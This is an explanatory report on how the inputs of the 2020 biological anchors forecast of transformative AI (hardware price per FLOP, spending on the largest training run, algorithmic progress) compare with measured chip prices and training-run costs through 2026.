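# How the biological anchors model's input projections compared with actual AI trends, 2020–2026

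## What the 2020 model projected and which parts can be checked

The biological anchors model is a 2020 forecast of when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Ajeya Cotra built it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) describes the model in four parts, which she labelled a work in progress, and runs to more than 200 pages with appendices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, judged in a 2022 summary that the report had probably shaped the views of many AI safety researchers.

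In the 2020 model, transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview by Filan (2021), Cotra described an economy that doubles every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years today. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (Grilo and Holm, 2022) quotes the equivalent threshold from the draft, growth of 20–30% a year.

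Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had already made forecasts from biology. They estimated the human brain's computing power, then predicted when a computer that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts underestimated the large expense of finding a program that would make such a computer useful. In machine learning, that search is training, which adjusts a model over an enormous number of examples until it can do the task.

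Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive by asking in which year an AI project could first afford enough computation to train a single transformative model. She acknowledged that the two dates could differ. Transformative AI could come sooner if several specialised models did the job together, or later if the computation were affordable but nobody had suitable data or training environments.

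### From dollars to a date

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform by the trillion. Because the quantities differ so widely, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. What a developer can afford in year Y is a product of two numbers:

affordable FLOP in Y = FLOP per dollar in Y × dollars spent on the largest run in Y

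FLOP per dollar is the training computation that one dollar buys, after accounting for utilization. Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Cotra assumed utilization of about one third, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 study of the model's computing side. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that rents for a dollar an hour would deliver 3.6×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at full speed and 1.2×10¹⁷ at one-third utilization.

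The dollar figures cover only the final training run, the single run that produces the model. They leave out experiments, failed runs, salaries and the cost of serving users. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison of Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, quotes Cotra's guess that a whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for its final run. Analysts can also price the hardware in more than one way. A rental price already spreads a chip's purchase cost over its working life. Analysts who start from purchase prices get a similar figure, the amortized cost, by charging a run only for the share of the hardware's useful life that it uses.

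On the other side of the comparison stands the training requirement, a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms shrink it:

required FLOP in Y = required FLOP with 2020 algorithms ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency by Y

Algorithmic efficiency means how little training computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. It is usually measured by its halving time, the time it takes for the required computation to fall by half. The model's probability for year Y is the share of its distribution over required training FLOP that lies at or below the FLOP affordable that year. Efficiency gains can be counted either by lowering the requirement or by keeping it at its 2020 level and multiplying the affordable FLOP by the gain, which gives a product called effective compute. Both methods give the same probability.

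Cotra estimated the requirement using six anchors. Three are the computation a human brain performs while growing up, all the computation performed over the course of evolution since the first neurons, and a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three are neural networks scaled to the brain that differ in horizon length, which is how long, in subjective time, a model must act before it gets one useful piece of training feedback. The resulting estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude.

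To see how the model produces a date, suppose that TAI needs 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's figures for 2025 were 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a $1 billion training run, which multiply to 4×10²⁶ FLOP, or 7.4 OOMs too few. At her starting rates, cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms together gain 0.36 to 0.42 OOMs a year, which would close the gap in 18 to 21 years, around 2043 to 2046. The model itself would give a somewhat later date, because none of the three trends continues indefinitely at its starting rate.

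### The best-guess inputs

*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that each trend follows a logistic curve, which is roughly exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Every input is therefore a starting level, a starting rate or a ceiling. The table gives Cotra's best guesses from 2020 and converts each doubling or halving time T into a yearly growth factor of 2^(1/T). A factor of 1.4x means growth of 40% a year. For the training requirement, the factor is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

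| Input | Best guess in 2020 | Growth factor | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4×10¹⁷ | – | Level |
| Halving time of the price of computation, from 2025 | 2.5 years | 1.32x | Rate |
| Highest FLOP per dollar by 2100 | 10²⁴ | – | Ceiling |
| Cost of the most expensive training run in 2025 | $1 billion, in 2020 dollars | – | Level |
| Doubling time of that cost, from 2025 | 2 years (2.5 in Hadshar) | 1.41x (1.32x) | Rate |
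| Highest spending on one run | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows 3% a year | 1.03x | Ceiling |
| Halving time of the training requirement, from 2025 | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 1.41x to 1.22x | Rate |
| Most that better algorithms can cut the requirement | 1 to 5 OOMs, depending on the anchor | – | Ceiling |

Multiplying the first two rates gives growth of 1.87x a year in the physical computation of the largest run. With algorithmic progress included, effective compute grows 2.3x to 2.6x a year at the start of the period.

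Epoch AI gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as two years, while Hadshar lists it as 2.5. Cotra imagined a company that spends $1 billion on a final run in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, and in the passage that Hadshar quotes she called the implied doubling time "about two years". A hundredfold rise in 15 years is one doubling every 2.26 years, which could round to either figure. Spending also slows as it nears its ceiling, so an average over a longer period would be above two years. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison and agreed that 2.5 years was a sensible doubling time to use from 2025 onwards. The choice changes the final date by only about one year. Ignoring the ceiling, spending in 2040 would be about $180 billion with a two-year doubling time and $64 billion with a 2.5-year one, a gap of less than half an OOM.

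Cotra released a spreadsheet template for others to fill in, and separately her own best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. The template's placeholder values, which give all six anchors equal weight and the same two-year halving time, can be mistaken for her estimates. Her actual weights ranged from 5% to 30%, as Epoch AI reports, with a further 10% reserved for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Accounts also differ slightly on her range of halving times for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI and *Transformative AI and Compute* both put the upper end at three years, while Hadshar puts it at three and a half.

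The ceilings on FLOP per dollar and spending shape the far end of the forecast. At a steady 2.5-year halving time, FLOP per dollar would rise 6.4 OOMs to its ceiling in 53 years, by about 2078. The spending ceiling, 1% of American GDP, would reach about $2.2 trillion in 2100, given GDP of roughly $21 trillion in 2020 and growth of 3% a year. Together, the two ceilings limit any training run this century to about 2×10³⁶ FLOP. A large part of the 22-OOM range lies above that limit and would be within reach only if better algorithms sufficiently reduced the compute required.

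### Levels and rates

Cotra separated where she thought the world would be in 2025 from how fast she thought it would move after that, but people who check her forecast often conflate the two. According to Epoch AI, she started the projections in 2025 because she expected training runs to scale up rapidly between 2020 and 2025 and grow more slowly from then on.

The model's short-run and long-run growth rates for spending are very different. Cotra estimated that the cost of the largest training run would have to double about every six months, or grow 4x a year, to reach $1 billion by 2025. After 2025, the projected growth falls to 1.41x a year. Comparing actual growth from 2020 to 2025 with the 1.41x rate would therefore test her long-run projection on years it doesn't cover.

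Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, presents the inputs as yearly multiples, compares them with figures drawn partly from 2020–2025 data, and concludes that Cotra was close on willingness to spend. She may well have been, but for those years that conclusion has to rest on the $1 billion level or the steep rise towards it.

An error in a level shifts the projection by a fixed amount, while an error in a rate compounds. If FLOP per dollar in 2025 turned out ten times higher than Cotra expected and everything else went to plan, the line for affordable compute would shift up by one order of magnitude and cross a given requirement roughly two and a half years earlier. If the training requirement halves every year but the model has it halving every two, the model is off by a factor of 32 after ten years and nearly 6,000 after 25.

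Nor does a correction to one imply a correction to the other. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2025 to 3.8×10¹⁸, more than nine times the 2020 figure, and Hadshar pairs this new level with the same 2.5-year halving time. (Hadshar's comparison uses the 2022 number, so its verdict on "Cotra's forecast" of hardware is a verdict on the revision.)

The projection for algorithms also has a starting level. The compute requirement is for 2020 algorithms, but the halving times start in 2025, so the user has to estimate how far the requirement fell between those years. The template has a cell for this shift, with zero as the placeholder.

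### What the model put out

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that the computation for TAI is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI gives 47% for 2050 and places the 10% mark in 2031 and the median in 2052. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Grilo and Holm, read a median of 2053 from the spreadsheet, and Cotra rounded hers to 2050. The probability could not reach 100%, whatever happened to prices and budgets, because Cotra set aside 10% for the possibility that TAI requires more computation than any of the six anchors implies.

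Cotra warned that the model probably overstates the chance of TAI over the next few years and understates it beyond about 50 years, as Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, notes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary for lay readers. In the short run, obstacles that the model leaves out, such as regulation, could delay TAI. Over many decades, researchers would probably find routes to TAI that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

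She also gave conservative and aggressive variants, which Grilo and Holm collected from the fourth part of the draft. Her "most conservative plausible median" was about 2090 and her most aggressive was about 2040. Her best guess for the probability of TAI by 2036 was 18%, though she thought anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible. For 2100, her best guess was 80%, with a corresponding range of 60% to 90%. The 2036 date comes from a 2016 blog post in which Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years, an estimate Open Philanthropy wanted to check.

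Each variant is a view that Cotra could imagine a reasonable person holding. As Wildeford correctly pointed out, the variants are not the ends of a confidence interval. Their inputs differed as well as their conclusions. For instance, the conservative variant's figure for the largest run in 2025 was $300 million.

### What the record to 2026 can settle

By December 2026, analysts can compare the projected 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar with what developers paid for computation in 2025, and the projected $1 billion with what the largest training run cost. They can also compare the product of the two projections, 4×10²⁶ FLOP, with estimates of the computation used to train actual models. This additional check is useful because errors in the two projections could cancel when multiplied.

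The $1 billion is in 2020 dollars, or about $1.2 billion at 2025 prices. The forecast is for the first such run anyone completes, even if it is never made public. Cotra suspected in 2020 that the largest unreleased or proprietary models had already used 2 to 8 times as much computation as AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system, which she took to be the largest published run. A survey of published models could therefore underestimate the quantity she was forecasting.

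The rates are harder to score because less than two years of the period they cover has passed, which is too short to distinguish a doubling time of 2 years from one of 2.5 years with confidence. Longer trends from before 2025 are still relevant. If the price of computation had halved at a steady pace for a decade, that would be a reason to expect the same pace to continue, though Cotra already had part of that record when she chose 2.5 years.

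The forecast for algorithmic progress is further removed from what researchers can measure. They can track the computation needed to reach a fixed score on images or text, but Cotra was forecasting the computation needed to train TAI, which nobody had trained. She chose slower rates than the published ones because she expected progress on so broad a target to lag behind progress on narrow benchmarks.

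Nothing observed by 2026 could confirm the model's ceilings. No one will know for decades whether FLOP per dollar stops near 10²⁴, or whether spending on one training run can reach 1% of a large country's GDP. A measurement above a ceiling could disprove it sooner. The training requirement is even harder to test, because only the arrival of TAI would reveal its value. It also accounts for most of the uncertainty. Cotra told Filan that the two parameters most important to get right were the brain's computing power and the horizon length, which are both part of the requirement.

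Cotra put her effort roughly where she thought the uncertainty was. When she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she said she had concentrated mostly on the structure of the framework and that many of the numbers were still in flux. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote a long separate study of the brain estimate. Of the model's four main components (the 2020 requirement, algorithmic progress, spending and the price of computation), she said she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had done "very little research" on it, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces.

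Hardware prices had not been a main focus either. Cotra called those estimates "unusually unstable" and thought they were the numbers in the draft most likely to be "knowably mistaken". She wrote that the semiconductor industry regularly produces detailed forecasts of cost and efficiency, but that she had not read any of them or interviewed a hardware expert.

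## Hardware cost: how much computation a dollar buys

Analysts may calculate "FLOP per dollar" from a chip's purchase price, its hourly rental price or the cost of a finished training run. For the same chip in the same year, the highest figure can be seven or eight times the lowest.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses purchase prices to estimate how many calculations per second an inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip on which developers train most large AI models. Converting that speed into a total amount of computation per dollar requires an assumption about how long the chip will run. For example, the H100, the chip on which Nvidia's customers spent most in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000. Running at full speed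 for four years, it would perform about 1.25×10²³ FLOP, or 4.8×10¹⁸ per dollar.

Developers get less than that because the chip also needs a server, a network and electricity. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips made up 44% of the hardware and energy cost of an average frontier training run. Including the other costs lowers the figure to 2.1×10¹⁸, and the one-third utilization that Cotra assumed lowers it further to 7×10¹⁷.

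Rental prices give a similar answer. The H100's purchase price, spread over four years, comes to 74 cents an hour, but renters pay about $2. Epoch AI cited that industry rate, with a range of $1.50 to $3, when it estimated OpenAI's spending. The difference covers the server, the power, the building, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and the cloud company's profit. At $2 an hour and one-third utilization, an H100 delivers 6×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Rental prices vary widely, though. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s at prices from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 on the largest clouds.

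Cotra based her estimate on a rental price and a utilization rate, so it should be compared with rental prices and the cost of whole training runs. Her projection of 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2025 would look too low by a factor of twelve if compared with the H100's peak speed per dollar of list price, mostly because the two numbers measure different things.

### Where 4×10¹⁷ came from

Cotra's reference chip was the V100, an Nvidia GPU that rented for about $1 an hour. Its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 4.5×10¹⁷ FLOP per hour. At one-third utilization, a dollar therefore buys about 1.5×10¹⁷ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's starting figure of 10¹⁷ for 2020. With a doubling every 2.5 years, her starting figure grows to 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar by 2025.

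In 2022 Cotra decided that her starting point had been nearly ten times too low, for reasons that Hadshar quotes. The V100 was already being replaced in 2020 by the A100, which offered 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar. Big companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the public rental price. Utilization had also improved, "maybe to ~50% or so". Taking the middle of each range and a factor of 1.5 for utilization, 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 is 9.4, which raises the 2020 figure to 9.4×10¹⁷ and the 2025 figure to 3.8×10¹⁸. The 2025 figure would be 2.4×10¹⁸ with the low ends of the two ranges and 5.4×10¹⁸ with the high ends.

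The 2.5-year halving time was a compromise between two trends. Cotra took Moore's law to have meant a doubling every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but from about 2008 to 2018 price-performance had doubled only every three to four years. She thought the slower, recent trend was more informative and probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of technology, so she was unwilling to extrapolate a single slow decade over most of a century. A technical adviser also told her that the A100 seemed more consistent with a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years than one of 3.5. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected early on that her hardware forecast was too optimistic.

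She also checked the trend from below, by asking where the improvement could come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the sources she found for the next 20 years or so:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors (the traditional Moore's law) | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spreading research costs over longer product lives | 2 |
| Lower sale prices as designs change more slowly | 2 |
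| Economies of scale, specialization and closer optimization | 2 |
| All together | 144 |

The factor of 6 has two parts. Cotra believed that 70–80% of a GPU's cost went on moving data rather than on arithmetic, and that designs with memory closer to the processor could cut total costs by a factor of about 3. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could give another factor of 2. She expected the sixfold gain to come only once, within five to ten years.

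A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the trend she used, which would give a 256-fold gain. Better chips account for a factor of 18. The remaining factor of 8 depends on chips getting cheaper as the technology matures, which requires manufacturers to pass on their savings.

So far Nvidia's customers have seen little of that. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia charges relatively high margins. Google avoids them by designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, and paying manufacturing partners to make them. At that cost, Epoch's data show, the TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The saving on a whole training run is smaller, because servers, networks and power still cost money. If chips are 44% of the bill and become six times cheaper, the run becomes about 1.6 times cheaper.

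### Measured trends in chip prices

The most direct test of the 2.5-year figure covers the years before the forecast period. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the speed per dollar of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that it doubled every 2.46 years at 32-bit precision, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

For the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, computation per dollar doubled every 2.07 years. The sample is small, so the uncertainty interval is wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, and some of the faster improvement may only reflect laboratories starting to buy better GPUs. For the best GPU available each month, the doubling time was longer, at 2.95 years. Epoch AI settled on about 2.5 years and considered anything below 2 or above 3 implausible. That supports Cotra's rate, but only for list prices of GPUs in general, many of which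 nobody bought for AI.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, covers 24 chip models and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which excludes Cotra's 2.5 years.

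That result is tentative because twelve quarters cover barely more than one change of chip generation, and growth was very uneven. It was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise in two and three-quarter years, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

How much computation a dollar buys also depends on the unit. Chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits, so counting operations alone would make a chip look about twice as good each time its makers added a format half as long. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives an H100 the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

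The correction works less well for the GB300, the Blackwell chip that accounted for more than half of spending at the end of 2025. It is no faster than its predecessor, the GB200, at 16 or 8 bits; its advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Counting the GB300 at the GB200's speed would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by nearly a fifth and lengthen the doubling time between the first and last quarters to about 2.6 years. For training, the apparent acceleration since 2023 could therefore be mostly due to number formats.

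Developers save money when they can train with shorter number formats. Moving a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can yield up to twice as many operations from the same H100, which is the factor of 2 that Cotra foresaw. Neither of Epoch AI's trends includes this gain. The switch raises operations per dollar once but doesn't change the long-run growth rate unless formats keep shrinking, and there are not many bits left to remove.

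### What GPT-4 and later runs cost

GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, provides a check on how much computation developers actually got per dollar. OpenAI has published neither the amount of computation nor the cost, but the usual estimate of the computation is 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. According to widely reported but unconfirmed details, the training run used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at a third of their peak speed, which works out to the same number.

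The cost of training GPT-4 depends on the accounting method. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, and that the training run's amortized share, including electricity, was $40 million. They assume that hardware loses value by 0.14 OOMs a year, so it is worth 72% of its price after one year and 52% after two. A 95-day run would use up about 8% of the cluster's value at the start of the run. For a two-year-old cluster bought for $800 million, that is $35 million before electricity, close to their published figure. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, which would mean around $80 million for GPT-4.

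| Cost of GPT-4's final run | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| $40 million (amortized hardware and energy) | 5.3×10¹⁷ |
| $50 million (a round figure between the two methods) | 4.2×10¹⁷ |
| $80 million (cloud rental) | 2.6×10¹⁷ |
| $800 million (buying all the hardware) | 2.6×10¹⁶ |

The last row is not amortized, so it measures the capital a developer needs rather than the price of computation. OpenAI reached Cotra's 2025 level about three years early according to either of the first two rows, but was still somewhat short of that level based on rental prices.

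Evidence from later models is thinner. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI inferred from its benchmark scores that training took about 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. If the cost was between $20 million and $50 million, Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't provide an independent figure, because Epoch AI estimated its computation partly from its cost. In *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's 2025 model cost about $490 million. The training run took an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which works out to 1.0×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

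### The level and the halving time through 2025

Cotra's 2020 method works equally well for 2025, with the H100 in place of the V100. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that renting an H100 cost $2.36 an hour in June 2025, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. At one-third utilization, this comes to 5.0×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The table compares this figure with the other measures.

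| Measure | FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Compared with 4×10¹⁷ (2020 forecast) | Compared with 3.8×10¹⁸ (2022 revision) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price: H100 at peak speed for four years | 4.8×10¹⁸ | 12 times higher | 1.3 times higher | 2.5 years (2006–2021); 1.7 years (2023–2025) |
| Rental price: H100 at one-third utilization | 5.0×10¹⁷ | 1.3 times higher | 7.6 times lower | 2.9 years (2020–2025) |
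| Amortized cost of a whole run: Grok 4 | 1.0×10¹⁸ | 2.5 times higher | 3.7 times lower | 2.3 to 3.1 years (2022–2025) |

By the measures that match Cotra's definition, her original estimate of computation per dollar was too low by a factor of about 1.3 for a developer who rents hardware at market prices and about 2.5 for one that owns it. Her forecast was in 2020 dollars, and adjusting for inflation raises both factors by roughly a fifth. A factor of 2.5 is 0.4 orders of magnitude, about one year of projected growth from all the model's inputs combined.

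The 2022 revision overshot by more than the original had undershot, perhaps partly because it switched to a newer reference chip. Developers rarely train on the latest hardware. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020 and reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s two years after that chip came out, so an older chip was a fair guide to the cost of a real run. If Cotra had kept the V100 and corrected only for discounts and utilization, she would have gotten 1.5×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, much closer to the figure for Grok 4. Her discount may also have been slightly too large, since Cottier and colleagues found that renting cost about twice as much as owning, which is at the bottom of her range.

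Cotra's projected halving time of 2.5 years has been more accurate than either level. Comparing V100 and H100 rental prices gives a halving time of 2.9 years before adjusting for inflation and almost exactly 2.5 after. The whole-run estimate is based on only two models, GPT-4 and Grok 4, and is 2.3 years if GPT-4 cost $50 million or 3.1 if it cost $40 million, so it is too imprecise to distinguish 2.5 from nearby values. Only the purchase prices since 2023 suggest a clearly faster decline. If they are the better guide, a dollar would buy 3.7 times as much computation after ten years as Cotra projected. Astral Codex Ten called her "pretty close" on the price of computation, which is fair for the rate and roughly right for the original level.

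### Rising prices in 2026

GPU rental prices fell until the middle of 2025. The Silicon Data index dropped 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. Crosley's headline gives a larger drop of 64% for H100 rentals, but it compares a peak of $8 an hour with the cheaper offers of late 2025.

H100 rental prices began rising in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring, reports a 40% increase and a rush for GPUs, as demand surged for Anthropic's models and for open models, and newly funded AI companies looked for capacity. By October, public list prices had risen too. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's price for prepaid H100 capacity had gone from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour since August, and that the price at Runpod, a smaller cloud, had gone from $3.29 to $3.99. Lambda, another cloud, was charging $3.99 for an H100 in an eight-chip machine, up from $2.99 in 2025.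 At one-third utilization, a dollar spent at Lambda bought 4.0×10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and 3.0×10¹⁷ in October 2026. At the projected rate, it should have bought about a third more than in 2025.

Renting newer chips doesn't clearly buy more computation per dollar. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks posted prices from 75 providers and puts the median for the newest generation at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 in October 2024, though the mix of chips on offer changed in between. The B200, one of the Blackwell chips in this group, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. At $5.45 an hour, it therefore gives about as much computation per dollar as an H100 at $2.40, the H100's price in mid-2025. Prices for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour over the same two years, and only the oldest group got cheaper.

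Purchase prices have not fallen much either. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100s for sale at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. If the chip's price had fallen at Cotra's rate since 2025, it would have cost about $20,000.

AI chips also carry large amounts of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and SemiAnalysis reports that the surge in demand has raised its price too. DRAM's price decline had already slowed before then. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that a gigabyte became ten times cheaper about every five years from 1957 to 2020, but much more slowly after 2010. This matters because the largest factor in Cotra's list relied partly on making it cheaper to move data between memory and processor.

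None of her five factors accounts for demand. They cover what chips could cost to design and make, but developers pay the market price, and in 2026 companies serving AI to users were bidding for the same chips as companies training it. Developers who own their hardware don't pay the higher rents, but they forgo more income when they use it for training, because they could now earn more by renting it out or serving customers with it.

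So the price of renting computation for training stopped falling at the projected rate in 2026 and rose. We don't yet have a comparable measurement for buyers of new chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still shows performance per dollar growing by 49% a year, but its sales data for that figure end in December 2025. One bad year would not refute a 2.5-year halving time, because performance per dollar also barely changed between early 2023 and mid-2024, just before Blackwell chips roughly doubled it.

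## Spending on the largest training run

Cotra forecast the computing cost, in 2020 dollars, of the most expensive final training run by any developer, whether or not the model was released. Most news about AI spending concerns much larger sums: a developer's computing bill for a whole year, the purchase price of a cluster of chips, or the whole industry's investment in data centres. In 2026 these sums ranged from about 70 to more than 1,000 times the cost of the most expensive known training run.

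### From $20 million to 1% of GDP

Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run had already cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected the record to reach about $20 million by the end of that year, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion in 2025. Much of this rise comes in the first two years. After 2021, the projected cost grows 12.5-fold, which is 1.9x a year if the billion-dollar run comes at the end of 2025, or 2.3x a year if it comes at the beginning.

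For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated how much a company would spend on a whole project if it could see that a transformative model was worth building, and then how much of that would go to the final training run. From these estimates, she projected that spending on the largest run would double about every two years.

The ceiling of 1% of GDP is based on the largest government projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP a year at its peak, and NASA cost 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). The same shares of today's GDP are $122 billion and $244 billion, and 1% is about $305 billion. If spending on the largest run doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach the ceiling in about 2042.

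By 2022 Cotra had become a little less confident that anyone would complete a $1 billion run by 2025. That year she also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy, so the two revisions had opposite effects on the forecast.

### What the record runs cost

Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. Cottier and colleagues count the value that the hardware loses during the run. They multiply each chip's price by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and then by 1.23 to include the network, which brings the total for a $26,000 H100 to about $52,000. At their rate of depreciation, that equipment loses $1.93 an hour when new and $1.01 an hour two years later.

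This explains much of the gap between the cost of owning and renting. Excluding electricity, a developer that trains on its own two-year-old chips pays less than half the $2.36 an hour that an H100 cost to rent in mid-2025. With brand-new chips, it would save little.

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training computation at the time of its release. The cost of such runs grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x, and rental prices give nearly the same rate, 2.5x. Leaving out the models that Google trained on its own TPUs raises the rate to about 3x. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so their cost is partly a guess. Estimates for one TPU v4 range from $2,203 to $12,119. Cottier and colleagues used a middle value, which could make the chip cost of a Google run too high or too low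 by a factor of more than two.

The 2.4x growth rate describes years before the period that Cotra's 1.4x covers. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated it from GPT-4's $40 million and expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, about two years later than on Cotra's path. They also cite an April 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, earlier than either projection.

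Cotra's early spending projections were too high for publicly known models. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, was $4 million. That is a fifth of her figure for the end of 2020, although her figure also covered unpublished models. GPT-4 was closer to her projections. Its training run, which OpenAI finished in 2022, cost around $80 million at rental prices, matching her figure for the end of 2021.

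Epoch AI estimates that the training run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. Grok 4's cost $490 million, but Cotra's figure was still 2.4 times as high after adjusting for inflation.

But Cotra had priced computation at rental rates, and the estimated cost of the same run is higher at market rents. Grok 4's estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP would take about 420 million H100-hours at one-third utilization. Renting the chips would have cost $980 million at the mid-2025 price, or $630 million to $1.25 billion at rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The $980 million estimate is within a fifth of Cotra's figure.

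So whether anyone had spent $1 billion on a run by 2025 depends on the accounting:

| What counts as the cost | Had a known run passed $1 billion by 2025? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own amortized cost | No; the record was about $0.5 billion |
| The same computation at rental prices | Grok 4 was about there in 2025 dollars, and probably just short in 2020 dollars |
| Buying all the hardware | Yes, almost certainly; GPT-4's hardware had already cost $800 million |

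The second row matches Cotra's method, and by that measure her projected spending for 2025 was about right, perhaps slightly too high. By the measure in the first row, it was too high by a factor of 2.4 (0.38 orders of magnitude), or two and a half years of spending growth at her projected rate.

Neither estimate is precise enough to show whether spending is above or below a round number. The amount of computation, the hardware's rental price and its utilization are all uncertain, and the errors compound. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million for one model by the Chinese company MiniMax.

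### Runs since Grok 4

Published evidence suggests that spending on the largest training run had not passed $1 billion by mid-2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, puts the record as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, a less careful source, gives $388 million for the most expensive model and describes the billion-dollar run as still to come. Measured in FLOP, Grok 4 was the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026.

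Anthropic then disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. At the mid-2025 rental price, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $200 million.

That cost estimate could be too low, because it assumes one-third utilization throughout. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Chips are idle more often in that stage than in the first. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15–35% for the first stage and only 5–20% for reinforcement learning. If half the computation went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the estimate would rise from $200 million to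 about $430 million. The same adjustment could raise Grok 4's rental cost to well over $1 billion.

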